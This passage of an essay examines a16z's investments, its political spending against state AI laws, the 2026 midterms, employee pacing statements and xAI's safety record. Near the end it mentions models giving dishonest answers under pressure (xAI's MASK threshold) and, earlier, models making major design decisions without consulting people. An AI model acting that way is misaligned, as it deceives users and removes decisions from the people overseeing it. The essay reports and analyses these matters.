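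The survey can't show how a16z usually chooses companies, because Johnston picked the investments he considered most notorious and says the list isn't a full account of the portfolio. a16z took part in 182 funding rounds between the start of 2024 and September 2025, according to startupflow's *VC 2025*, and any investor with that many deals will have some embarrassing ones. Even with other investors' money included, the four rounds above total about $171 million, less than 0.2% of what a16z manages.

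Finding out whether a16z has more than its share of bad companies would require judging random samples from its portfolio and those of rivals such as Sequoia, without knowing who had funded which company. The Midas Project didn't do this, and it had a reason to look for bad cases because it campaigns against lax AI companies. a16z didn't respond to the group's request for comment.

Even so, the cases show what a16z will accept. Doublespeed and Cluely advertised the deception, so the firm can't have been surprised by it. But neither company speeds up AI progress. Someone who wants AI to cure diseases has no particular reason to fund fake influencers unless they also expect to make money from them. These investments look more like ordinary laxity than accelerationism.

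The people Doublespeed deceives aren't its customers and have no way to refuse the product, so it would be a weak defence if Andreessen said that markets should decide which products deserve to exist.

### Money for cautious companies too

a16z also invests in companies that advertise their caution. It has held shares in OpenAI since at least 2023. In September 2024 it was one of several investors that put $1 billion into Safe Superintelligence, whose co-founder Ilya Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist and had voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever said that the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. It is hard to imagine a plan less like Cluely's.

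*The Power Brokers*, published in a16z's own newsletter, claims that the firm's portfolio includes 44% of the value of all AI "unicorns", private companies worth at least $1 billion. That figure counts the whole value of each company, although a16z may own only a small part of it. Still, holding stakes in so much of the industry is close to buying the whole market. The firm seems to choose companies for their growth prospects, and to care much less whether the founder is afraid of AI.

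There is little evidence on whether a16z sets safety terms for the companies it funds, such as requiring them to test models before release. Contracts between investors and start-ups are private, so the lack of published terms is only weak evidence that none exist. In November 2023, about 35 venture firms, including General Catalyst, signed voluntary commitments on responsible AI. a16z apparently didn't, which is unsurprising because Andreessen had attacked "tech ethics" in his manifesto a month earlier. But many other firms didn't sign either, and the commitments weren't binding.

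The cases above are weak evidence that a16z leaves such matters to the founders. The known pressure on Civitai came from payment companies, and on Character.AI from lawsuits and the public. If a16z asked either company to change, it did not do so publicly.

### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024 a16z campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill to regulate large AI models. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, about five times the estimated number for GPT-4. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut down any copies of the model they controlled. The state could have sued a developer who failed to take reasonable care and so caused a disaster, such as mass deaths or an attack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage.

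a16z's main objection concerned open weights. A company that published a model might be liable for what strangers did with it, so it might stop publishing, and start-ups that built on free models would lose them. This was a reasonable worry. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, amended it so that a developer would no longer be responsible once someone else had spent $10 million retraining the model, but most harmful retraining costs far less than that.

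The bill isn't a clear test of a16z's beliefs, because the firm had interests in both start-ups and large companies. A small start-up can't spend $100 million on a training run, so the burden would have fallen on the large companies, and a16z says it defends start-ups against them. But a16z also owned shares in OpenAI and in Musk's company xAI, and Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, whose free models many start-ups used. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill too, and their commercial interests were reason enough.

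Musk supported SB 1047 even though xAI would have had to comply with it. He sided with caution, against his company's apparent interest.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying it judged models by their cost and size and might miss small but dangerous ones. He was arguing for a different rule rather than for faster AI development. Some prominent academics and Democratic members of Congress had also asked him to reject the bill, so a16z can claim only part of the credit.

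### Little Tech and its friends in government

In July 2024, during that fight, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) said in *The Little Tech Agenda* that they would support politicians who supported "Little Tech", their name for start-ups, and oppose those who opposed it, regardless of their party or their views on other issues. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups, mainly because big companies use regulation to keep small ones out.

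Later that month they endorsed Trump. Mike Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt and is scornful of both men, has published parts of the podcast in which they explained why. They had discussed AI with Trump over dinner, and Horowitz quoted him as saying that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win. Horowitz compared early regulation to outlawing cars because somebody might build one that does 500 miles an hour. He also said that the government should regulate when something happened that needed it. This is much milder than the manifesto's claim that any slowdown causes deaths.

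Their spending in the 2024 elections suggests that AI wasn't yet their main concern. They gave $70 million to groups that back cryptocurrency and $7 million to one that backed Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school. In the podcast, Horowitz called his firm the largest crypto investor in the world.

They soon had allies in office. On his first day, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Sriram Krishnan left a16z to advise the White House on AI, and Scott Kupor, a longtime partner at the firm, became head of the federal personnel office. In March 2026 Trump named Andreessen to his council of science and technology advisers, which Sacks chairs. Engadget also reports that regulators dropped a lawsuit against the crypto exchange Coinbase,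 an a16z investment, but says donations alone can't explain such changes.

Trump had already promised in his platform to revoke Biden's order when they endorsed him. They may have influenced that platform over dinner, but the timing is also consistent with them backing a candidate who already agreed with them.

### Overriding the states

Because the White House was friendly to AI companies, their greatest legal risk came from the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which mainly requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

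Trump then tried to bypass Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. Johnston credits a16z with successfully pushing for the order. But a president can't repeal a state's law, and a few days later New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which imposes duties on frontier developers much like those in SB 53.

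The case for one national rule has some merit. A start-up with ten employees can't follow fifty different laws, and a model trained in one state reaches people in all of them. The disagreement is mostly about what would replace the state laws. A ban on state rules might make AI safer if it came with a strong federal law, but on its own it would leave developers with almost no duties specific to AI.

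A committed accelerationist should prefer no rules, while a company that sells in every state should want a single predictable rule. Publicly, a16z and its allies have mostly asked for a single light rule, which is closer to the company's position, though they may just be realistic about what Congress would pass.

### Leading the Future

A month after the Senate's vote, a16z and others launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* that the network had $100 million behind it and aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation. By July 2026, it was spending its money to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who proposed them, according to Stan (2026) in *What AI companies want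 for their midterm millions*.

The network copied Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, and even shares a strategist with it. It has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so it can reward friends in both parties. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an entry in Molly White's database of technology money, lists the main donors:

- Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in August 2025 and the same again in February 2026.
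- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each in September 2025.
- The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 in October 2025.

The database puts the network's total at $80.8 million, so a16z's founders supplied about 62%, and they and the Brockmans, a married couple, supplied 93%. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) found that a16z and its founders had provided all of the $25 million the lead committee raised in the first three months of 2026.

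Axios also reported that the network said it had raised more than $140 million by April. Part of the gap may be pledges, and part may be money that went through Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors.

Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million in all, but in the autumn of 2026 he told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give the second half because it had become "so much of a distraction", Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes the decision to pressure from his employees.

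A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from people at Anthropic. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to a non-profit affiliated with Public First early in 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), but barred it from spending the company's money on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Both camps could profit from the rules they ask for.

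### What the money bought in 2026

The largest fight was in June, in a Democratic congressional primary in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran and lost. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, about a fifth of its spending on candidates, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him.

The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the accelerationists didn't gain an ally in Congress. Their spending may still have achieved its purpose by deterring other legislators. Someone considering an AI law in another state now knows that sponsoring it could bring $8 million of hostile advertising, and might drop the idea before anyone hears of it. This kind of influence is hard to measure because nobody can count laws that legislators never proposed.

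After the primaries the network became cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races and had $34 million in the bank, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Sledge calculates that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested general-election races. A campaign finance expert told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public hates data centres.

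These were some of the races that drew their money:

| Race | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, $8.1 million against Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
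| Florida 25th | Leading the Future, $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); Public First, $857,000 for his opponent | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

The industry spent more on Graham's race than on any other competitive race in November, and her opponent made the money an issue by calling her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the next morning.

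Both industries can still advertise a high success rate because they mostly backed candidates who were already likely to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 that were in doubt. That is 84 of 92, or 91%, but the money could have made a difference in only a few of them. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. This spending can make candidates grateful, but the wins don't show that voters agree with the donors.

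The defeats don't prove that voters disagreed either. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that half of the network's spending supported Republicans and that Democrats won control of Congress. Many of those Republicans would have lost with or without AI money. The ballot measures are better evidence because they were directly about AI infrastructure. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

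Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million. Altman, whose colleague was one of its main donors, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

### When Washington slowed AI itself

The worst setbacks for accelerationists came from the administration they had helped to elect. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. By its own terms the order created no licence, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Masnick points to reports that officials were furious with Meta, the one frontier developer that wouldn't let them vet its models.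 In October an analysis in Lawfare called the arrangement a licensing system in practice.

This went much further than Biden's order, which required companies to report their tests but never took a model off the market. In 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz had treated that order as a reason to change presidents. Masnick, writing while Anthropic's models were still offline, says the two investors had not commented on Trump's actions. He concludes that they had wanted access to power all along.

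That conclusion is too quick, though the episode counts against them. They may have objected in private, and someone who advises the president has a reason to do so. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI, in which a16z has a stake, and funds the other side in politics, so its misfortune did them little harm. But the limits on GPT-5.6 hurt a company they partly own. Anyone who thinks that delaying AI kills people should have spoken up when the government delayed two of the best models in the world.

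The administration was more helpful to accelerationist investors in September. Amodei published his call to pace AI development on Saturday, September 12, and Trump rejected it the next day. Sacks refused the antitrust exemption that a joint slowdown would probably need, since competitors who agree to hold back a product can be taken to court.

Sacks would leave the matter to liability and the market. In a post that the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) quotes approvingly, he wrote that after the Hugging Face incident it was "simply good business" for OpenAI and Anthropic to give up some power for reliability. He may be right about unreliable products, but customers have less reason to avoid a model that is reliable for them and dangerous to other people.

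Sacks attributed Anthropic's caution to its business interests. Critics explain his allies' enthusiasm for speed the same way, but a business motive would not prove either side wrong.

The administration had rejected pacing but still asked for safety promises. In October Brockman and five other technology executives signed an accord with Trump. According to the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網, they agreed to independent audits and to prevent their AI from getting into systems unexpectedly. The Business Index's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Wants AI Safeguards Yet His $25 Million Backs Candidates* (2026) contrasts this with his donation to Leading the Future. The two are compatible if he wants federal safeguards and no state ones, but a voluntary accord is much weaker than the state laws the network opposes.

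### What ordinary business interest predicts

Even if nobody at a16z had any views about the future of civilisation, the firm would still want to protect its investments. If a gift of $50 million raised the value of a $100 billion portfolio by just 0.05%, the portfolio would gain as much as the gift cost. Most of that gain would go to the people whose money a16z invests. If the partners keep about a fifth of the profits, a typical share, the value would have to rise by 0.25% for them to break even. A gift would meet that threshold if it had a one-in-twenty chance of preventing rules that would cost the portfolio 5% of its value.

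Industries that have no manifesto also spend heavily on politics. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counted $50.1 million from technology and AI corporations for Leading the Future at one point in the campaign, and $43 million from online betting companies for their own super PAC. Crypto companies had given $189 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes the same pattern in decades of spending by oil and drug companies. Both groups campaign against corporate money in politics, but the sums come mostly from public filings.

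a16z's own gifts are also spread the way an investor would spread them. It gave $47.5 million to Fairshake for the 2026 elections, almost as much as to Leading the Future, and another $12 million went from the firm and its founders to Trump's super PAC. Follow the Crypto, a database of political gifts, lists smaller sums to Senate committees of both parties. A belief that AI saves lives doesn't explain half of this. Techno-optimism in general might, because Andreessen wants every technology to move faster, but so would owning a lot of crypto companies.

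Self-interest alone does not easily explain why a16z pays so much more than anyone else. When a law fails, every AI investor benefits, including those who gave nothing, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Conway gave a hundredth of what Andreessen and Horowitz did. Belief could account for the difference, but so could the unusual breadth of a16z's holdings or the hope of favours that only a big donor gets.

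a16z has made more difference to politics than to products. Cluely would probably have raised its $15 million elsewhere, and Safe Superintelligence certainly would have found other investors. Leading the Future would have been a much smaller network without the founders' $50 million. But California and New York still passed their laws, and the political results so far are modest: partial credit for one veto, an executive order that left the state laws in place, and a warning to legislators that may or may not have deterred them.

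a16z would give a stronger sign of belief by spending money to oppose a restriction that applied only to its competitors, or by publicly criticising a president who had given its founder a post. It had a chance to do both in June 2026.

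## Hiring and what the builders believe

Founders and investors choose a company's direction, but employees train the models, run the tests and write the safety reports. An accelerationist founder could affect that work by hiring people who agree with him, or by making life difficult for those who don't. The largest public sign of what employees at the leading companies think is the pacing statement of July 2026, a request for the American government to help develop ways of slowing frontier AI research.

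### Who signed and who didn't

The statement had 1,171 signatories soon after its release and later 1,324, by the count of the programmer Simon Willison. A copy of the list from the first day, 28 July, has 1,134 entries. Four companies account for all but 18 of them:

| Company | Signatures | Signed anonymously | Signers as a share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 24% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 18% | 3.3% |
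| Google | 191 | 35% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 18% | Not known |

The last column comes from Andrew Trask, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Trask divided a slightly later count of signers by the number of staff on LinkedIn. His figure for Google is probably too high, because he used a headcount of about 10,000 for Google DeepMind, and some signers work elsewhere in Google.

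Senior people signed at a higher rate than the table suggests. They included Anthropic's chief executive and four of its other co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Meta's chief scientist. Recruiters and salespeople also signed. An exact count by rank isn't possible because hundreds of people gave no job title, and "Member of Technical Staff" is the title of both little-known engineers and Mike Krieger, who co-founded Instagram.

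Meta is the best test of whether a leader's views silence his staff. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg published an attack on talk of AI doom and on centralised regulation the day the statement came out. His chief scientist signed anyway, as did 50 other Meta employees under their own names. Meta signers were no more likely to hide their names than signers at OpenAI, which endorsed the statement. But anyone really afraid of Zuckerberg would not have signed at all, since even anonymous signers had to prove their identity to the organisers.

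Nobody from xAI, Extropic or Mechanize was on the list that day, but a missing signature is only weak evidence that someone opposes pacing. Suppose half the employees of a company agree with a statement and a fifth of those sign it. Then 10% of the staff sign, about the rate at Anthropic. Learning that an employee didn't sign lowers the chance that they agree only from 50% to 44%.

People sometimes don't sign for ordinary reasons. One supporter was on holiday while the organisers collected names, and wrote *We Should Slow Down* afterwards to make up for it. The same essay praises companies that release open weights and calls a future with two corporate gatekeepers dark, so a person can want AI to develop more slowly and also be more widely spread. A small company can also have no signatories by chance. Mechanize has about 35 staff, and if each had been as likely to sign as an OpenAI employee,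 there would still have been a 31% chance that none of them did. The organisers were also looking for people at frontier companies, and neither Mechanize nor Extropic trains frontier models.

Chance can't explain the low number of signatures from xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. a16z's *Careers at xAI* puts its workforce at between 1,000 and 5,000, so even Google's low rate would have produced at least 19 signatures. xAI's staff may disagree with the statement or fear Musk, or the organisers may have known nobody there. Some likely signers may also have left. In *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, Wayt counts more than 50 researchers and engineers who quit after SpaceX bought the company, and names Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines among the firms hiring them.

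Whether AI company employees sign a statement depends at least as much on its wording as on their employer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted only 15 current employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI who had signed the statement, which called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Nine months later, more than a thousand people at the same three companies signed the pacing statement. The Hugging Face incident had alarmed many of them in the meantime, but the pacing statement also asked for much less.

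The statement asked for so little that some people who favor faster AI development could sign it. OpenAI has employed open supporters of e/acc, including the person who designed the movement's logo. One signer there, Vie McCoy, wrote to "my accelerationist followers" promising to fight any permanent pause and describing a galaxy full of artificial superintelligences as something to look forward to. At Google, Danny Sawyer thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely hard and might do more harm than good. He signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked reaction to a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatures therefore show that many builders want a way to slow down, but they are much weaker evidence of when those builders would use it.

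### What surveys add

The signers chose themselves, so a survey sent to a whole profession should be more representative. AI Impacts, the research group Grace founded, ran the largest one in late 2023. It wrote to people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, answered. In one question, it asked for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the average to about 16%.

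Another question came close to measuring accelerationism. Respondents picked the speed of AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. Wanting faster progress was therefore common among AI researchers at the time, well beyond those who used the e/acc label.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a report it published in March 2025. About 70% opposed halting research on AGI until someone finds a way to control it fully. But 77% thought building systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit should take priority over pursuing AGI directly.

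A month later, Pew Research Center published a survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States. Of these, 56% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Experts in industry may be more confident because they know their employers better, because they already trusted the industry when they joined it, or because it is uncomfortable to think badly of the firm that pays them.

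None of the three surveys reports founders separately from employees, so they can't show whether founders are keener on speed than the people they hire. All the answers also date from before 2025, when AI did far less of the research at the leading laboratories than it does now. A researcher who wanted faster progress in 2023 may no longer want it.

### What the job advertisements ask for

Extropic has an accelerationist founder, but its job advertisements mostly don't ask for people who share that belief. Its careers page, *Thermodynamic PIONEERS*, asks for scientists and engineers who are "excited about building the future of computing" and doesn't mention e/acc. In August 2026 the company had five open posts, according to the job site Clera: two for analogue chip engineers and one each for a test engineer, an experimental physicist and a machine-learning scientist. None was a safety job,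 as one would expect at a chip designer whatever its founder believed.

Mechanize's job advertisements used to be more direct about its goal. In February 2026 the company advertised for a senior software engineer at $375,000 a year and described its goal as "the full automation of the economy". By June, another advertisement for the same job title described only the training environments and the coding models they improve. That version would put off hardly anyone, while readers who objected to the goal could have skipped the earlier one. Either way, the salary would attract plenty of people with no opinion about the goal.

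Mechanize's own description of working there doesn't list belief as a requirement either. The company judges engineers by how many good tasks they produce each month, considers 40 hours a week enough, and lets them choose most of their own subjects. The main condition is that a task must expose an important ability that frontier models lack. One of the failures the company likes to find is a model making a major design decision without consulting the people concerned when it should have. A laboratory that trains on such tasks gets a model that consults people more, which most safety researchers would welcome. But the company also rewards engineers for finding other things AI can't do and helping to teach them, and neither the condition for tasks nor the job advertisements exclude dangerous skills.

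The frontier laboratories advertise for safety staff. OpenAI had at least three such posts in the summer of 2026: *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* and *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* in June, and *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* in August. Anthropic had at least two on its safeguards team in August, *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* and *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards*. A company with thousands of staff can easily afford a few safety posts.

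Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the leading laboratories' job openings in early March by type of work. Sales and related work made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year before. Research made up 12% and 7%. They didn't count safety separately, but even if every research opening had been for safety work, Anthropic would have been advertising more than two sales jobs for each safety job, and OpenAI four. One advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, so the ratio of actual hires could be quite different.

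xAI had 290 open posts in September. None of the two dozen newest concerned AI safety, and most were for electricians, technicians and engineers at its data centres around Memphis. That isn't much to go on. If 14 of the 290 had been safety posts scattered at random, there would still have been a better than one in four chance of seeing none among those two dozen. The company had advertised a safety post for its image generator in June, and an alignment post that had closed by July. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.)

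Anthropic comes closest to asking for a belief about AI. In its advertisement for an alignment research engineer, it seeks someone who cares about "making AI helpful, honest, and harmless". An xAI application form for alignment work in 2025 required candidates to name the most urgent problem in AI safety, which tests whether they have thought about the subject without requiring a particular answer. Accelerationist founders may not need such questions, because anyone who looks up Extropic soon finds Beff Jezos's writing, and people who dislike it can apply elsewhere.

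### Leaving and staying

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the pacing statement as an Anthropic employee, resigned on 8 September 2026. In a post that drew more than 115 million views, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", the phrase Nolan (2026) used for her Fortune headline. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he also urged other staff to rethink their work.

His resignation is unusually good evidence of belief because it cost him money. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Someone who was merely tired of the job would probably have stayed until November.

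Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both men, who seem to agree about the danger even though Coxon left the company and Hubinger stayed. Coxon also wrote that executives who sound calm in the press express fear in private.

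Fortune (2026) counted this as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at the frontier laboratories since 2023. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and had also signed in July, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. On 8 October Bengio, the AI pioneer who had signed the 2023 pause letter, urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies.

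Departures like these can change what a company's staff believe on average, even if nobody there asks applicants about their views. Suppose a hypothetical company has 1,000 employees, 300 of whom are seriously worried about AI, and each year 30% of the worried and 10% of the others leave. In the first year it loses 90 worried people and 70 others. If it replaces everyone who leaves from a pool in which 30% are worried, 48 of the 160 new hires are worried. The number of worried staff falls to 258 after one year and about 170 after five, and eventually settles at 125. It falls further if worried people also stop applying, as Bengio's advice implies they should.

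Fast growth can have the same effect without anybody leaving. If the same company doubled in size and only 10% of the newcomers were worried, the worried share would drop from 30% to 20%. Sales is the largest category of open posts at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so growth may be changing the average there more than resignations are. But some jobs matter more than others, and the average doesn't reflect that. The person who writes the safety reports can insist on including an embarrassing test result, which salespeople can't do however many of them are worried.

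One argument for staying is that good practice spreads. A former Google DeepMind employee recalls, in a discussion of *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, that Anthropic's work on safeguards had influenced what he did at DeepMind. Employees can also put pressure on their leaders in ways outsiders can't. OpenAI's staff seem to have talked Brockman out of giving a second $25 million to Leading the Future, and the pacing statement got so much attention because its signers still worked at the companies it was about.

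But worried employees also improve their companies' products and make the companies more respectable. Those who are still due shares have a financial reason to believe the arguments for staying, and Coxon at least freed himself of the suspicion that money was swaying him.

The choice depends a good deal on who would get the job next. A public resignation does little harm to safety at the company if an equally careful person is waiting to take over, and it may warn everyone else. But if a team is struggling to find anyone who will challenge the launch schedule, it could lose the only person doing so. Bengio's advice therefore looks better suited to an engineer who improves models' capabilities than to someone in Robinson's old post.

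## Does a leader's stated belief predict a company's conduct?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a call to slow the improvement of AI models. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Musk, who heads xAI, backed it the same day. Musk's entire endorsement was "Dario is right". Yet the three companies differ in how careful they are, which we wouldn't expect if a leader's statements about AI predicted his company's conduct. People explain this difference in several ways.

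### Belief, cover or competition

The simplest explanation for a company's conduct is that its leader means what he says. Founders decide what kind of company to start, whom to promote and what to do when the evidence is unclear. Many safety measures are also inexpensive. Writing a system card takes a few employees a few weeks. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can spare that time, so neither rivals nor shareholders force it to skip the card, and its leader's beliefs can strongly influence the choice. Founders' beliefs also affected which companies exist. Musk and Altman helped start OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what Google might do with AI, and Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic partly because he wanted more attention to safety.

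In an essay for Citation Needed, Molly White argues that effective altruism and e/acc are better suited to followers "retroactively justifying their choices" than to influencing important decisions. She says each can justify almost anything. An effective altruist can defend taking a well-paid job at an arms company on the grounds that he will give the money away, and an accelerationist can defend nearly any product on the grounds that technology does more good than harm in the end. She also asks where to find the billionaires who adopted either philosophy and then concluded that their fortunes were indefensible.

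That is a good question to ask about billionaires, but it is less damaging when asked about people with less money. White grants that some effective altruists give away much of their income and live modestly, and Coxon's shares at Anthropic are another exception. White's main point still holds, because a doctrine flexible enough to excuse any act can't be used to predict what its followers will do.

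People who attribute companies' conduct to competition can accept that every leader is sincere. A leader may think AI is dangerous and that his own company is more careful than the others. He expects a less careful company to take the lead if he stops, so his fear of AI becomes a reason to continue. His rivals reason the same way, and they all end up moving at about the same speed. On this view, a company's position in the race and the laws that bind it predict its conduct better than its leader's speeches do.

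The three explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Companies whose leaders disagree | An expensive safety measure | A new leader with different beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief drives conduct | Behave differently | A worried leader pays for it | Conduct changes |
| Belief is cover for profit | Differ only in what they sell and to whom | Nobody pays unless customers, courts or officials care | Speeches change and conduct doesn't |
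| Competition drives conduct | Behave alike if they are equally close to the frontier | Companies pay if their rivals have to | Little changes |

A leader's beliefs and competition can also explain different decisions. Fear of AI may lead someone to found a laboratory, and competition may then determine how fast it works.

### Do both sides share one ideology?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the dispute between accelerationists and safety-minded builders is mostly between people with related beliefs. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want technology to improve the human body and mind, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future. They argue that all seven movements share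 a hope that very powerful AI will bring humanity or its successors to a kind of utopia.

In their *First Monday* paper, Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the movement's discriminatory attitudes persist in the companies building AGI, and that these companies' systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They also say the builders use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, presents the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an answer to why so many people came to want AGI.

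Torres (2026) has since applied the idea to Amodei in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, which comments on a New York Times profile. In the profile, a young Amodei, at Princeton in 2007, enthuses to a friend about Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil predicted that technological change would become so fast that it would transform human life irreversibly. Torres once worked as Kurzweil's research assistant and once believed that nothing could stop the arrival of superintelligence. Maréchal finds the same outlook in Musk, who speaks of AI carrying "the light of consciousness".

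This theory gets something important right. Amodei, Altman and Musk all say AI should slow down, but all three are still training stronger models. Gebru and Torres want researchers to give up AGI and build systems for defined tasks, because people can write safety procedures for those. No frontier laboratory is cautious by that standard. The theory is also right about shared hopes, since Verdon and many longtermists both want intelligence to spread to the stars.

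But a shared ideology can't explain why the companies differ so much. Nor does it explain why Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to build the rationalist movement, now wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI. The claim about eugenics has some basis, because the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, also led the British Eugenics Society. Still, an idea's origin is poor evidence of what a company will do with it seventy years later. The claim would need evidence that the old attitudes influence the companies' products or decisions.

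### xAI's record

Musk has warned about AI for longer than anyone else who runs a frontier laboratory. He has called it an existential threat since 2014, according to Fortune (2025), and has campaigned for stricter regulation. He signed the pause letter and supported SB 1047. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, xAI and other laboratories promised to be open about what their models could do and how they had assessed the risks.

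xAI was slow to keep that promise. It published an eight-page draft of a safety framework in early 2025, then missed its own deadline for the final version, according to 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*, which quotes TechCrunch. The non-profit SaferAI called xAI's risk management "very weak" in a study cited by Dataconomy. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, its best model at the time, without a system card. Critics had faulted other laboratories, including Google and OpenAI, for publishing theirs late, but xAI had never published one for any version of Grok.

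xAI (2025) finally issued its framework on 20 August. It covered malicious use and loss of control, and it set numerical limits. One of them became notorious. The company would release a model as long as it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK, which puts models under pressure to say things they don't believe. A model can do badly on such a test without being a habitual liar. But the watchdog who wrote AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. xAI then broke its own policy almost at once by releasing a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, according to company documents that Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, describes.

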